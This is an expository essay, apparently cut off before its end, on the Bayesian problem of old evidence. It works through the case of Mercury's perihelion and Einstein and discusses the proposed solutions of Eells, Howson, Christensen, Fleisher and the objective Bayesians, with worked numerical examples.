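# Can Evidence Known Before a Theory Confirm It? The Old-Evidence Problem and the 1974 Case for Dark Matter

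## What the old-evidence problem is

The problem of old evidence is a difficulty for Bayesian confirmation theory, which treats a scientist's confidence in a hypothesis as a probability and counts a fact as evidence for the hypothesis if learning it raises that probability. A fact that is already known can't be learned again, so it seems unable to raise the probability of a new hypothesis. Yet scientists often argue for new theories from facts known for decades, and some of these arguments are among the most persuasive in the history of science. The philosopher Clark Glymour set out the problem in 1980. Eva and Hartmann, in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, report that many philosophers still see it as one of the most pressing challenges to the Bayesian account of scientific reasoning, and that none of the many proposed solutions is definitive.

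The usual example is Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, but scientists often support new theories with evidence that was already known. In 1974, for instance, two papers argued that galaxies sit inside massive unseen halos, drawing largely on existing measurements.

### Evidence as a rise in probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Betting gives a rough measure of it: someone who will pay at most 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true has a credence of 0.2 in the claim. Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability and change by a rule, conditionalization. On learning E, the person's new credence in a hypothesis H should equal the old credence in H given E, written P(H|E), which is P(H & E) divided by P(E). The credence in H before the update is the prior and the credence after it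 is the posterior. Bayes's theorem connects them:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

The term P(E|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H is true. How far the evidence moves a credence in H depends on the Bayes factor, P(E|H) / P(E|not-H), which divides this likelihood by the probability of the same evidence if H is false. Multiplying the prior odds on H by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

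An astronomer might have a credence of 0.2 in a hypothesis about how a planet formed. The hypothesis entails that the planet has a faint ring, so the probability of a ring is 1 if the hypothesis is true and, the astronomer thinks, 0.25 if it is false. Before anyone looks, the probability of a ring is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. A telescope then shows the ring, and the astronomer's credence in the hypothesis rises to 0.2 × 1 / 0.4 = 0.5. The prior odds were 1 to 4, the Bayes factor is 4, and the posterior odds are even.

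Bayesians say that E confirms H for a given person when that person's P(H|E) is greater than their P(H). Van Fraassen (1988) points out in *The problem of old evidence* that this makes confirmation depend on the person's current opinions. The same E can confirm H for one scientist but not for a colleague, or for the same scientist on Monday but not on Tuesday.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides learning E into two stages. First, experience raises the person's credence in E from a value between 0 and 1 to 1 itself, without any inference. The person then conditionalizes on E, which updates their other credences. The rule therefore assumes that the credence in E started below 1. Once it reaches 1, no later conditionalization can lower it.

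### The derivation

Suppose now that a scientist knows E before anyone has thought of H, so that P(E) = 1. The probability that H is true and E false cannot exceed the probability that E is false, which is 0. Hence P(H & E) = P(H), and P(E|H), which is P(H & E) / P(H), equals 1 so long as P(H) is not 0. Bayes's theorem then gives

P(H|E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H)

The posterior equals the prior, so by the definition E does not confirm H. The same steps with not-H in place of H give P(E|not-H) = 1, so the Bayes factor is also 1. If the astronomer in the example had known about the ring all along, the figure of 0.25 would have been 1 and the credence would have stayed at 0.2. The derivation does not depend on the content of H, so E confirms neither a theory that explains it in detail nor a theory about an unrelated subject.

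Glymour (1980) concluded in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* that something must be wrong with the Bayesian account, since old evidence plainly confirms new theories. Copernicus argued for a sun-centred system from observations that astronomers had gathered over millennia, rather than from startling new predictions. Newton argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's already well-established second and third laws. Most later writers have worked with Glymour's third example, the orbit of Mercury.

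### Mercury from 1859 to 1915

Mercury orbits the sun in an ellipse that slowly rotates, so its perihelion (the point closest to the sun) gradually moves forward. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this motion per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier recognised a remainder that Newtonian gravitation did not explain, and he attributed it to an unknown planet inside Mercury's orbit, which became known as Vulcan.

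Glymour recounts how confidence in the anomaly grew in steps. Around 1890 Simon Newcomb recalculated it with new values for the masses of the planets and got a substantially higher figure. Both Le Verrier and Newcomb had approximated an infinite series by its first terms without proving that the series converged, so it remained possible that the anomaly was a mathematical error. Eric Doolittle removed that doubt in 1912 by getting nearly the same value as Newcomb with a wholly different method. By 1915 the accepted figure for the unexplained advance was 45 seconds per century, give or take 5.

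Einstein presented his explanation to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on 18 November 1915. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, give a translation of the paper. For a planet whose orbit has semi-major axis a, eccentricity e and period T, the theory implies that the perihelion advances in each revolution by

ε = 24π³a² / [T²c²(1 − e²)]

radians, where c is the speed of light. For Mercury this is about a tenth of a second of arc. Mercury completes some 415 revolutions in a century, and the total comes to 43 seconds. The formula contains no quantity that Einstein could have adjusted to get the answer he wanted, since a, e, T and c all had measured values already. For Earth and Mars the match was poorer (4 and 1 seconds from the formula, against 11 and 9 from the astronomers), but Einstein attached little weight to those observations.

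Einstein called the Mercury result an important corroboration of the theory, and years later he told the physicist Adriaan Fokker that it had given him heart palpitations. He gave part of the reason in his popular book *Relativity*, where he wrote that classical mechanics could explain the anomaly only with improbable hypotheses devised for that purpose alone. In general relativity, every planet's elliptical orbit has to turn, and Mercury's turns fastest. According to Glymour, other physicists found the argument enormously forceful. He thinks it is a fair conjecture that without it the British would not have mounted their 1919 eclipse expedition, which measured how much the sun bends starlight.

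It is less clear how much the anomaly mattered to Einstein himself. In June 1913 he and Michele Besso had done a very similar calculation with a preliminary version of the theory, the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory, which accounts for only 18 seconds of the anomaly. Einstein kept quiet about the shortfall and went on working on the theory. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, but they add that it seems to make getting the number exactly right less important. In 1952 Einstein wrote to Max Born that the equations would be convincing even without the perihelion motion and the other two classic tests.

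However, in a letter to Arnold Sommerfeld of 28 November 1915, Einstein listed the 18 seconds among his reasons for abandoning the *Entwurf* theory. The philosophical problem requires only that Mercury's anomaly counted for a good deal in 1915, when astronomers had known of it for half a century. The reactions at the time are strong evidence that it did, whether or not it settled the matter.

### Why near-certainty does not help

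One possible reply is that nobody is ever completely certain of an astronomical measurement. Van Fraassen remarks that this would be the most effective response possible, since it would eliminate the problem. He finds it remarkable that even Richard Jeffrey, who extended conditionalization to uncertain evidence, did not dismiss the problem that way.

Suppose the credence in E is 0.999 and H entails E, so that the likelihood is 1. Then P(H|E) = P(H) / 0.999, and a prior of 0.2 rises to 0.2002. The ring, which had a probability of 0.4 beforehand, raised the same prior to 0.5. E still meets the definition of confirming H, but the Bayes factor is about 1.001, compared with 4 for the ring. Since no likelihood can exceed 1, no hypothesis with a prior of 0.2 can gain more than about 0.0002 from evidence that is already 99.9 per cent certain. So the problem is also one of degree. An increase in credibility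 of one part in a thousand would not explain why physicists in 1915 were excited that general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit.

Support comes out larger if it is measured by the difference between P(H|E) and P(H|not-E), a proposal by David Christensen that Sprenger (2015) explains in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*. If H entails E, P(H|not-E) is 0, so the support in the example is 0.2002 even though E is nearly certain. But when P(E) is exactly 1, the measure has no clear value, because calculating P(H|not-E) involves a division by zero. And when P(E) is just below 1, every consequence of a theory supports it to almost the same extent, roughly the theory's own prior probability. The anomaly of Mercury would then support general relativity no more than the fact that dropped stones fall does.

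Glymour anticipated two other quick replies. The first is that the theory may not entail the exact figure astronomers measured. This is true, but the theory may well entail that the figure lies in a certain interval, which is what astronomers believed anyway. The second is that an ideal Bayesian would have thought of every theory in advance and so would never meet a new one. This is also true, but Bayesians set out to explain how scientists actually argue by supposing that good scientists are approximately ideal Bayesians, and scientists commonly argue from old evidence, which does not fit that supposition.

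An appendix to *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues that the apparent problem comes from misunderstanding how Bayesian analysis works. Its example is a lottery that John has won. Even if everybody knows that he won, his chance of winning was tiny on the theory that the draw was fair. On this view, a likelihood depends on the theory and not on what people know, so Mercury's orbit can have considerable value as evidence for general relativity.

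This reply is natural, and statisticians do use likelihoods like this. But P then no longer represents anyone's present credences, so the probabilities have to come from somewhere else. The rules of a lottery determine John's chance, but no rules determine how probable a 43-second anomaly would be if general relativity were false, and we can't calculate a Bayes factor without that probability.

### The static and the dynamic problem

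Glymour's argument covers several situations that need different treatment. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells (1990) sorted them by whether the theory or the evidence came first, and by when one asks whether the evidence confirms the theory.

| Eells's name | Which came first | When the question arises | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old new evidence | The theory | After scientists have learned E | Static |
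| Old old evidence | The evidence | Some time after the formulation of the theory | Static |
| New old evidence | The evidence | At the formulation of the theory, or just after | Dynamic |

Eells further divides the cases where the evidence came first by whether someone designed the theory to explain E.

The last column is Sprenger's simplification. The dynamic problem is to explain why confidence in a theory rises when someone finds that it accounts for a known fact. Einstein's confidence rose in November 1915 even though he had no new data. Pregel (2023) insists that a solution must make sense of an insight that comes to a person who already knows E. The static problem is to explain why a known fact still counts as evidence after all the updating is done.

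The static problem arises for successful predictions as well as for evidence known before the theory. The 1919 eclipse measurements were new when they came in, so they could raise physicists' credence in general relativity. Once physicists had accepted them, the measurements had a probability of 1 or close to it. From then on, they confirmed the theory barely or not at all in the Bayesian sense, though physicists went on citing them.

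Eells answers by treating confirmation as an event. E is evidence for H, for a given person, if learning E in the past raised that person's credence in H. E remains part of that person's evidence for H even though the event cannot recur. The order of learning therefore matters, as he shows with a numerical example. H has a prior probability of 0.5, which becomes 0.7 given E alone, 0.9 given another fact F alone, and 0.8 given both. A scientist who learns E first goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.8 on learning F, and counts E as evidence for H. One who learns F first goes to 0.9, then drops to 0.8 on learning E, and counts E as evidence against H, although both now know the same facts and have the same credence in H.

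Eells was undecided about whether this is a fault. It seems to be one if the aim is to understand scientific argument, because two people who agree about everything else would disagree about whether E counts for or against H, and their only reason would be the order in which they had learned things. Sprenger has a separate objection. Where E came before H, the event that Eells needs must come from a solution to the dynamic problem, and most such solutions attribute the rise in confidence to the discovery that H implies E rather than to E itself.

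### Glymour's conclusion

Glymour himself considered this last idea, that confidence in the theory rises because someone learns how it bears on the old fact, and he thought it was in a sense correct. That person has found a "logical or structural connection" between the known fact and some part of the theory, and in Glymour's view this connection is why the fact counts as evidence. But he denied that the connection is simply entailment, and he thought degrees of belief were "at best, epiphenomenal", meaning that they result from judgments about evidence but play no part in making them.

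Glymour argued mainly from scientific practice. Except for the most radical innovations, scientists who hold different theories largely agree about what evidence would be relevant to a new one, and they support their claims of relevance with detailed calculations that don't include anyone's level of confidence. So relevance seems to depend on objective features that link statements of evidence with statements of theory, and the interesting task is to identify those features. He went on to develop a theory of confirmation along these lines.

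He wrote that none of his arguments against the Bayesians was decisive, and that their scheme was "undoubtedly correct" in important respects. A Bayesian can accommodate the agreement among scientists, since people with very different priors may share the same likelihoods and so agree about which theory a result supports. But as the derivation shows, once E is certain, the likelihoods in a scientist's current credences are all 1, so a Bayesian who appeals to shared likelihoods has to say where else they come from.

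### Theories built to fit and theories that turn out to fit

Some theories are built to fit old evidence, but Einstein did not build general relativity to fit Mercury's orbit. In the autumn of 1915 he changed his field equations and arrived at equations that hold in all coordinate systems, and the 43 seconds followed from them. He told David Hilbert that he had derived the result without any guiding hypotheses, according to Weinstein's *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022).

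Still, *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*, an editorial note in Einstein's collected papers, traces his interest in the anomaly back to a letter of 1907. He tested his theories against Mercury's motion, and a poor result helped turn him against one of them. The anomaly therefore had some influence on which theory he chose, though it supplied none of that theory's content.

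Other theories do take their content from the known result. In the 1840s, well before Le Verrier announced the anomaly of Mercury, he and John Couch Adams in England both studied irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and worked out what unseen planet would produce them. The philosopher John Worrall notes that they designed their theory specifically to entail these irregularities, which astronomers already knew about. He does not consider this procedure automatically illegitimate, but he thinks there are two types of empirical support and that we have to distinguish them.

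Eells is stricter. He holds that if scientists designed H to explain E, then E does not confirm H, and P(H|E) = P(H) is the right result. Any support for H must then come from elsewhere, such as its simplicity, independent evidence, or the fact that it would explain E. Sprenger is similarly cautious in stating the problem, writing that old evidence seems to confirm a theory "at least if" its inventor reached it on independent grounds.

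Le Verrier's career shows why people are wary of counting already known evidence in a theory's favor. He explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers never found it. Both hypotheses fitted the known anomalies because he had chosen them to do so.

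## Judging the evidence as if it were not yet known

If E cannot support H because we are already certain of E, we could ask how much E would support H for someone who did not yet know it. The philosopher Colin Howson developed this answer in a series of papers from 1984 to 1991. Sprenger quotes the first, in which Howson measures the support E gives H by how much a person would change their odds on H if they now learned E. The person sets aside only E and keeps everything else they know today.

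Howson removes E from the person's background knowledge K, which is everything the person knows. He then applies the usual definition of confirmation to the person's counterfactual credences, the ones they would have if they knew only K − {E}. Howson thinks Glymour's problem comes from misusing the Bayesian theory by leaving in K the very evidence whose effect is in question. *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas* (Xu, 2025) reports a comparison from the textbook Howson wrote with Peter Urbach, in which the mistake is like dividing both sides of 2x = 3x by x, when x is 0, and concluding that 3/2 = 1.

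Howson's own illustration is a coin. Suppose someone has watched ten tosses, eight of which came up heads, and only afterwards hears the suggestion that the coin has an 80 per cent chance of landing heads. The only alternative is that it is fair. The person is certain of the eight heads, so on their actual credences both likelihoods are 1. Once they set the tosses aside, each hypothesis gives the result a definite probability:

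P(8 heads | biased) = 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.302

P(8 heads | fair) = 45 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.044

The 45 is the number of ways to arrange eight heads among ten tosses. The Bayes factor is about 6.9, so a credence of 0.1 in the biased coin rises to 0.43. It makes no difference whether the suggestion came before or after the tosses.

Howson's proposal also avoids the problem that the order of learning posed for Eells. The two scientists who learned E and F in different orders both remove E and keep F. Both then see that learning E would lower the probability of H from 0.9 to 0.8, so they agree that E counts against H.

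### Removing one belief from many

E is hard to remove from K if K is deductively closed, meaning that it contains everything that follows from its members. If E is in K, then so are "E or Q" and "E or not-Q" for any claim Q. Together these two entail E, so E still follows from what remains after E alone is deleted. Charles Chihara pointed out in 1987 that simple deletion fails when K is closed. In his example, as Xu describes it, K also contains two beliefs, A and B, which jointly entail E. Removing E then requires giving up A, B or both, and Chihara thought it would be extremely difficult to state a general rule for choosing.

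One belief can also support another without entailing it. A physicist who forgot the anomaly of Mercury, but remembered that astronomers had looked for a planet inside Mercury's orbit, could guess that something was wrong with the orbit. After 1859, people did many things because they knew about the anomaly, and their records would still point to it. Even after we remove E from the physicist's beliefs, the credence in E might therefore stay close to 1, and E would again give H almost no support. According to Xu, Glymour doubted from the start that anyone could remove old evidence completely.

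Howson (1991), in *The 'old evidence' problem*, says that Chihara's objections are easily answered. As Xu reconstructs his replies, Howson treats K as a list of logically separate claims, not a deductively closed set, so we can remove E as we would any item from a list. If the remaining claims still make E probable, he accepts that E gives H little support, since H then has no special advantage in accounting for E.

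Neither reply is entirely convincing. If K is only a list, the result of removing E can depend on how the list was written. Suppose one scientist's list contains A and E, while another's contains A and "if A, then E". Both are committed to the same claims. Removing E leaves the first scientist with A. The second list implies E without containing it, so the second scientist has to give up either A or the conditional. Sprenger adds that one of the main attractions of Howson's approach was that it kept the standard Bayesian assumptions about rationality, which include closure.

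The other reply works if E remains probable because the old theory predicted it. A fact that Newton's theory already explained would give us little reason to prefer Einstein's. But E may remain probable only because the person remembers other reports of it, such as Newcomb's figures. These reports are evidence that the anomaly exists, but they don't help Newtonian gravitation explain it, so they shouldn't reduce the credit that Einstein's theory gets. To apply Howson's method properly, we have to remove the testimony for E along with E but keep the theoretical reasons for expecting it. That seems feasible for Mercury, but it requires judging which beliefs are testimony and which are theoretical reasons, and the rule "remove E" gives no way to do this.

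Xu also describes a different proposal, by Chen Xiaoping and Li Hongqin (2014) and by Zhang Jianfeng (2021), who remove the old theory from K instead of the evidence. The old and new theories are then treated equally, and E raises the probability of whichever makes E more likely. This works only if P(E) is below 1, since otherwise both likelihoods are 1 as before. To keep P(E) below 1, Chen and Li suppose that scientists leave an anomaly out of their background knowledge while they continue to trust the old theory. Scientists sometimes do that, but by 1915 astronomers had accepted the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and the problem of old evidence arises because they had accepted it.

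### What the person would have believed

Using the person's actual credences from just before they learned E might avoid these problems, but Sprenger objects that belief in E may have grown gradually, so that no such moment exists. Confidence in Mercury's anomaly did grow gradually, and nobody at any stage had a credence in general relativity for it to raise. The objection is serious, but Howson's 1984 wording doesn't require past credences, because it concerns a change in the person's present odds.

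It may also be that nobody would have thought of H without E. Xu quotes the philosopher John Earman's suggestion that Einstein might never have proposed relativity if he had not known about Mercury. That is doubtful, because the anomaly contributed so little to the theory's content. It is much more plausible for Vulcan, which Le Verrier proposed only because of the anomaly. If he had never heard of the anomaly, he would probably never have thought of Vulcan, and so would have had no credence in it, high or low. Fleisher's *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* mentions a more extreme case from the literature, in which learning E saved the person's life, so that without E they would have had no credences about anything.

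Even where the counterfactual credences exist, they can give the wrong answer. Xu retells Patrick Maher's example of a successful novelist who takes the popularity of his books as important evidence of their literary merit. He knows that many unpopular novelists think the public has terrible taste. If he did not know that his own books were popular, he might well agree with them, and then popularity would not raise his credence in the books' merit. Yet given his present opinions, their popularity is evidence of merit. In *Measuring Confirmation*, Christensen (1999) concludes from such cases that the facts that determine what someone would have believed are often irrelevant to how their actual beliefs support one another.

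A person can suppose that they don't know E without predicting what their life would have been like if they had never learned it. Le Verrier can keep the hypothesis of Vulcan in mind, set the anomaly aside, and ask how strongly the hypothesis would lead him to expect the anomaly. The novelist can do the same while keeping his present views about readers. This seems a better interpretation of Howson's question than the biographical one used in all these examples, and it avoids most of the strange cases. It leaves open how the person arrives at the probabilities.

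### Where the numbers come from

People often judge known evidence as if it were not yet known. Wagenmakers, in *The Problem of Old Evidence*, gives the example of a dice game yesterday in which an opponent with a reputation for cheating rolled four sixes in seven throws. It seems legitimate to ask how probable that result was with a fair die and with a loaded one. A fair die gives four sixes in seven throws about 1.6 per cent of the time. A die that lands on six half the time does so about 27 per cent of the time, so the Bayes factor is about 17 in favour of the loaded die. We can likewise judge a weather forecaster on forecasts for past days, provided that the forecaster did not have access to the outcomes.

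As with the lottery that John won, the hypotheses here determine the likelihoods. Xu objects that in most of science they don't, and cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon's requirement that we be able, at least in principle, to find out what the probabilities are, since a concept of probability is useless otherwise. Conditionalization won't supply these probabilities either. Xu reports an argument by Peter Brössel and Franz Huber that it tells people how to update their actual credences, but not how to get from those to counterfactual ones.

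General relativity predicts an extra advance of 43 seconds for Mercury, which falls inside the measured range of 40 to 50, so P(E|H) is close to 1. P(E|not-H) is harder to estimate. Suppose a physicist who sets the anomaly aside is 90 per cent confident that, if general relativity is false, the unexplained advance is within 5 seconds of zero, and spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over values from −100 to 100. The range from 40 to 50 then has a probability of 0.1 × 10/200 = 0.005, and the Bayes factor is about 200. A less confident colleague might put 50 per cent near zero and spread the other half over the same values, which gives a probability of 0.025 and a Bayes factor of about 40.

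These figures are invented, and a different pair of physicists could differ by more, but both of these physicists would conclude that Mercury strongly supports general relativity. To bring the Bayes factor close to 1, a physicist would have to expect an advance of between 40 and 50 seconds without either general relativity or the observations, and it is hard to see what would justify that. Sprenger therefore goes too far for this case in writing that Howson's credences are so indefinite that we can hardly determine whether the support is strong, weak or nil. Howson's method can show that a piece of old evidence is strong without measuring its strength exactly.

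The method may not preserve what Bayesians wanted from it. Xu argues that it turns old evidence into a kind of new evidence and so never defends the standing of old evidence. Fleisher worries that it changes the subject, since we wanted to know whether E is evidence for H, not whether it would be if things were different. This objection is not decisive if we interpret the method in terms of supposition. We often find out what a component of a machine does by considering how the machine would run without it, and the answer tells us about the actual machine. Sprenger agrees with Howson that the Bayesian theory is essentially counterfactual, and he builds counterfactual credences into his own solution. Howson, however, eventually decided that the subjective theory cannot solve the problem, according to Error Statistics' *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017).

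### Measuring support without removing the evidence

Christensen tries to get the support out of the person's actual credences. The usual measure, P(H|E) − P(H), records how much further H would rise if the person became certain of E. Someone who is already nearly certain of E has already given H most of the benefit, so there is little left to record. Christensen corrects for this by dividing by the distance that the credence in E still has to go:

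S = [P(H|E) − P(H)] / P(not-E)

With P(E) at 0.99, for example, the division multiplies the remaining increase by 100. Because P(H) is the average of P(H|E) and P(H|not-E), weighted by P(E) and P(not-E), the top line equals P(not-E) × [P(H|E) − P(H|not-E)]. The factor P(not-E) cancels, and

S = P(H|E) − P(H|not-E)

Suppose a fair die has landed out of sight. H is the claim that the number is odd, and E is the claim that it is 1, 2 or 3. Then P(H|E) is 2/3 and P(H|not-E) is 1/3, so S, the difference between them, is 1/3. An observer then glimpses the die, which raises their credence in E to 0.99 but gives them no other information. Their credence in H rises from 0.5 to about 0.663. The usual measure of support drops from 0.167 to 0.003, and even the Bayes factor drops from 2 to about 1.015. S is still 1/3, because the glimpse changed the probability of E but not the probability of H given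 E or given not-E.

S becomes unstable when the person learns more than one thing. Suppose H is now the claim that the die shows a six. An even number supports H to degree 1/3, and a multiple of three supports it to degree 1/2. If the person becomes 99 per cent certain that the number is even, the support from "even" stays at 1/3, but the support from "multiple of three" rises to 0.99. Once the person is nearly certain of both facts, both give H almost the maximum support, and the difference between them has disappeared. Earman rejected the measure because it erases differences in this way. Christensen replies that this can't be the problem of old evidence, since either fact could become nearly certain by itself without changing the support it gives H.

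A second example has the opposite result. Someone has a credence of 0.5 that deer live in a wood. Finding droppings at one particular spot would make them almost certain, and so would finding a shed antler at another, so both have an S of about 0.5. Once they find the droppings, S for the antler falls almost to zero, because deer are now very probable with or without an antler. When they find the antler too, S for the droppings also falls almost to zero. They are now confident that there are deer and have two excellent pieces of evidence, but according to S neither gives significant support.

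Christensen argues that we ordinarily distinguish specific evidence from background assumptions. When we ask what the antler shows, we ignore the droppings but still assume that deer shed antlers. Credences alone don't mark this distinction, so he concludes that no measure based purely on them will match our judgments. He offers S as a tool for understanding confirmation and doesn't claim that it is a correct account.

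He adds that removing only the antler from the person's knowledge would not help, because the droppings would still make deer almost certain. This counts against Howson's method only if support is measured by the difference between two probabilities, and Howson spoke of odds. Suppose the droppings have brought the odds on deer to 99 to 1, and an antler at that spot is a hundred times more likely if deer live in the wood than if they don't, whether or not there are droppings elsewhere. Learning about the antler would then raise the odds to 9,900 to 1. The probability rises by less than 0.01, but the Bayes factor is 100, just as it would have been without the droppings. So Howson's method can treat both the antler and the droppings as strong evidence if we measure the change by the Bayes factor.

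Christensen accepts that his measure is undefined when P(E) is exactly 1, because he thinks nobody should be completely certain of a claim that could have been false. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends a version of the same measure, extends it to certainty with a type of conditional probability that is defined even when P(not-E) is 0. It represents someone who is certain of E but still has an opinion about how probable H would be if E were false, a situation the person has ruled out. Sprenger remarks of this kind of move that if the missing value has to come from counterfactual credences, Christensen's measure may not have much advantage over Howson's proposal.

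### Dividing the mind into fragments

Will Fleisher keeps the second set of credences but proposes that the person actually has them. He draws on work in the philosophy of mind that divides a person's beliefs into fragments, each of which guides different tasks. The philosopher David Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. He presumably relied on different beliefs at different times and never noticed the conflict. Similarly, someone who can't name a country with three u's in its name may agree at once that Uruguay is one. A single credence doesn't describe this person well. Fleisher would assign a credence of perhaps 0.01 for naming a country and more than 0.99 for answering the question about Uruguay.

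In Fleisher's account, a fragment consists of a task, a probability function for that task and a body of accessible background knowledge. When Einstein evaluated general relativity in the light of Mercury's orbit, he opened a fragment whose background knowledge did not include the anomaly in that orbit. His credence in the anomaly was below 1 in this fragment, so the anomaly could raise his credence in the theory in the ordinary way. He remained certain of the anomaly in the fragment he used for teaching astrophysics. A physicist who reconsiders the evidence today can also open a new fragment that leaves out the anomaly, so the proposal covers both the dynamic and the static problem.

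Without restrictions, this would let anyone justify almost any verdict by choosing a convenient fragment. Fleisher therefore requires a person's fragments to start from the same or similar credences, which represent the person's standards for responding to evidence before they have any. For any two fragments, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities they initially assign to each possible state of the world must stay below some threshold. This prevents someone from trusting induction in one fragment and rejecting it in another.

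Fleisher also needs a rule for what remains in the background knowledge after E is removed, so Chihara's objection applies here too. He looks to theories of belief revision, which study how to give up a belief in a logically closed set. If a person believes P, "if P, then R" and R, and wants to stop believing R, they must also give up one of the other two. One theory recommends giving up whichever has less explanatory and informational value. Fleisher acknowledges that no such rule is generally accepted, and that several different sets of remaining beliefs may be permissible. He considers this a problem for Howson, who needs a fact about what the person would have believed, whereas fragmentation needs no such fact and can permit more than one answer.

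The proposal removes some of the difficulties, because under it, it doesn't matter whether Le Verrier would have thought of Vulcan without the anomaly, or whether a person would have survived without learning E. But interpreting Howson's question as a supposition removes them too, and Fleisher concedes that the two accounts are formally very similar. He says that the version Howson and Urbach gave in 2006 would be formally identical to one version of his own.

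Fleisher's use of fragmentation also differs from the cases that motivate the idea. The person who can't think of Uruguay has temporarily lost access to something they know, while a physicist evaluating general relativity can still recall Mercury's orbit and deliberately ignores it. Fleisher recognises that this kind of fragmentation is deliberate, and argues that even ideally rational people would benefit from it. But it is still hard to tell how opening such a fragment differs from supposing that one doesn't know E.

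The proposal restates the entanglement objection more than it removes it. One permissible fragment might leave out the anomaly but keep Newcomb's and Doolittle's calculations, which make the anomaly almost certain. Another might leave out the calculations as well. Mercury would give general relativity hardly any support in the first fragment and a great deal in the second. Permitting several answers is harmless if they roughly agree, as the two invented Bayes factors for Mercury did, but these two answers differ widely. For readers who want a stricter rule, Fleisher suggests ranking beliefs by their objective relevance to evaluating the theory and keeping the more relevant ones. That would presumably exclude the first fragment. However, he says that no formal procedure can produce the ranking, which depends on the details of each case, so the person has to make some judgments of relevance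 before using the probabilities to make others.

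## Support as a relation that does not depend on what anyone knows

"All crows are birds" and "Jack is a crow" entail "Jack is a bird", whether or not anyone has noticed. Some philosophers think evidence supports theories in a similar way. On their view, P(H|E) measures how strongly E supports H, and this support is a relation between the two claims that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Entailment is the limiting case, in which the support is 1. If they are right, Mercury's anomaly doesn't support general relativity any less because astronomers already knew about it, and we don't have to ask what they would have believed if they hadn't known.

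Climenhaga (2023) defends this view in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*. He distinguishes how strongly B supports A from how strongly someone whose evidence is B does, would, or should believe A. In his view, the degree of support determines how confident that person should be.

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, traces this old idea through the economist John Maynard Keynes, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who all treated probability as an extension of logic. This approach is now usually called objective Bayesianism. Howson turned to it after giving up the subjective theory, and argued that it solves the problem of old evidence.

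### The Bayes factor for Mercury

The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz had already given this solution in 1983, in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*. He treats likelihoods as timeless relations and calculates P(E) from a list of competing hypotheses. For each hypothesis, he multiplies its prior by the likelihood of E on that hypothesis, then adds up the results. However well known E is, P(E) is below 1 unless every hypothesis on the list makes E certain. Rosenkrantz reports that Glymour readily conceded at a conference that old evidence is no difficulty for an objective Bayesian.

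Howson applies this to Mercury. Let M be the astronomers' figure for the unexplained advance, 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5, and let C be the other relevant physics and astronomy of the time. P(M|general relativity & C) depends only on what follows the bar, the theory and C. The theory predicts 43 seconds, which is within the astronomers' range, so Howson sets this likelihood at 1. Classical theory predicts no unexplained advance, so it gives M a tiny probability. If general relativity had a prior of 0.1, P(M|C) would be 0.1 × 1 plus 0.9 times that tiny number, or about 0.1.

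Howson says only that the Bayes factor is very large, but we can estimate it by assuming that errors of measurement follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation σ. A measured value of 45 is 2 away from Einstein's prediction and 45 away from the classical one, so

Bayes factor = exp[(45² − 2²) / 2σ²] = exp(2021 / 2σ²)

If the astronomers' 5 seconds is the standard deviation, the Bayes factor is exp(40.4), or about 4 × 10¹⁷. However, earlier astronomers often quoted the "probable error", the distance from the true value that half of all measurements exceed. A probable error of 5 seconds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.4, which gives a Bayes factor of exp(18.4), or about 10⁸. Both numbers are enormous, but the first is several billion times the second only because we read "give or take 5" differently.

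Neither figure should be taken literally, because both allow only for random measurement errors. Glymour pointed out that until 1912 the anomaly might have come from a mistake in the mathematics. Suppose there was still one chance in 10,000 of such a mistake, and that it could have produced any figure from −100 to 100 with equal probability. A twentieth of that range lies between 40 and 50, so the probability of M under classical theory would be at least 0.0001 × 0.05. The Bayes factor could then be at most about 200,000, whichever standard deviation we used.

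The arithmetic is the same as in the counterfactual method that Howson used to defend, and he notes that his textbook with Urbach calculates P(M|C) in the same way, but the probabilities represent different things. In the subjective theory they have to match the person's actual beliefs, so someone who knows M can't coherently give it a probability below 1. An objective Bayesian can, because the probability is relative to C, and C need not include everything the person knows. In a discussion on Error Statistics, the statistician Bill Jefferys said more bluntly that P(E) has no meaning until we state what it is conditional on.

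We still have to decide what goes into C. As before, we have to leave out both M and the reports of it, or the Bayes factor will be close to 1. The objective theory makes this easier, since it gives a definite answer for each choice of C and nobody has to imagine a physicist who had never heard of the anomaly. But it does not determine which C to use in measuring how strongly M supports Einstein's theory.

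### Why priors are still needed

The Bayes factor here is large, but Howson uses an example to argue that a Bayes factor can't measure support without priors. Suppose someone tosses a fair-looking coin 100 times, and let E be a report of the proportion of heads, which is about what we would expect from a fair coin. The hypothesis that E is true and most of the moon is made of green cheese entails E, so the probability of E on that hypothesis is 1. This is higher than the probability of E on the hypothesis that the coin is fair, so by the Bayes factor alone, the tosses support the green-cheese hypothesis over the fair-coin hypothesis.

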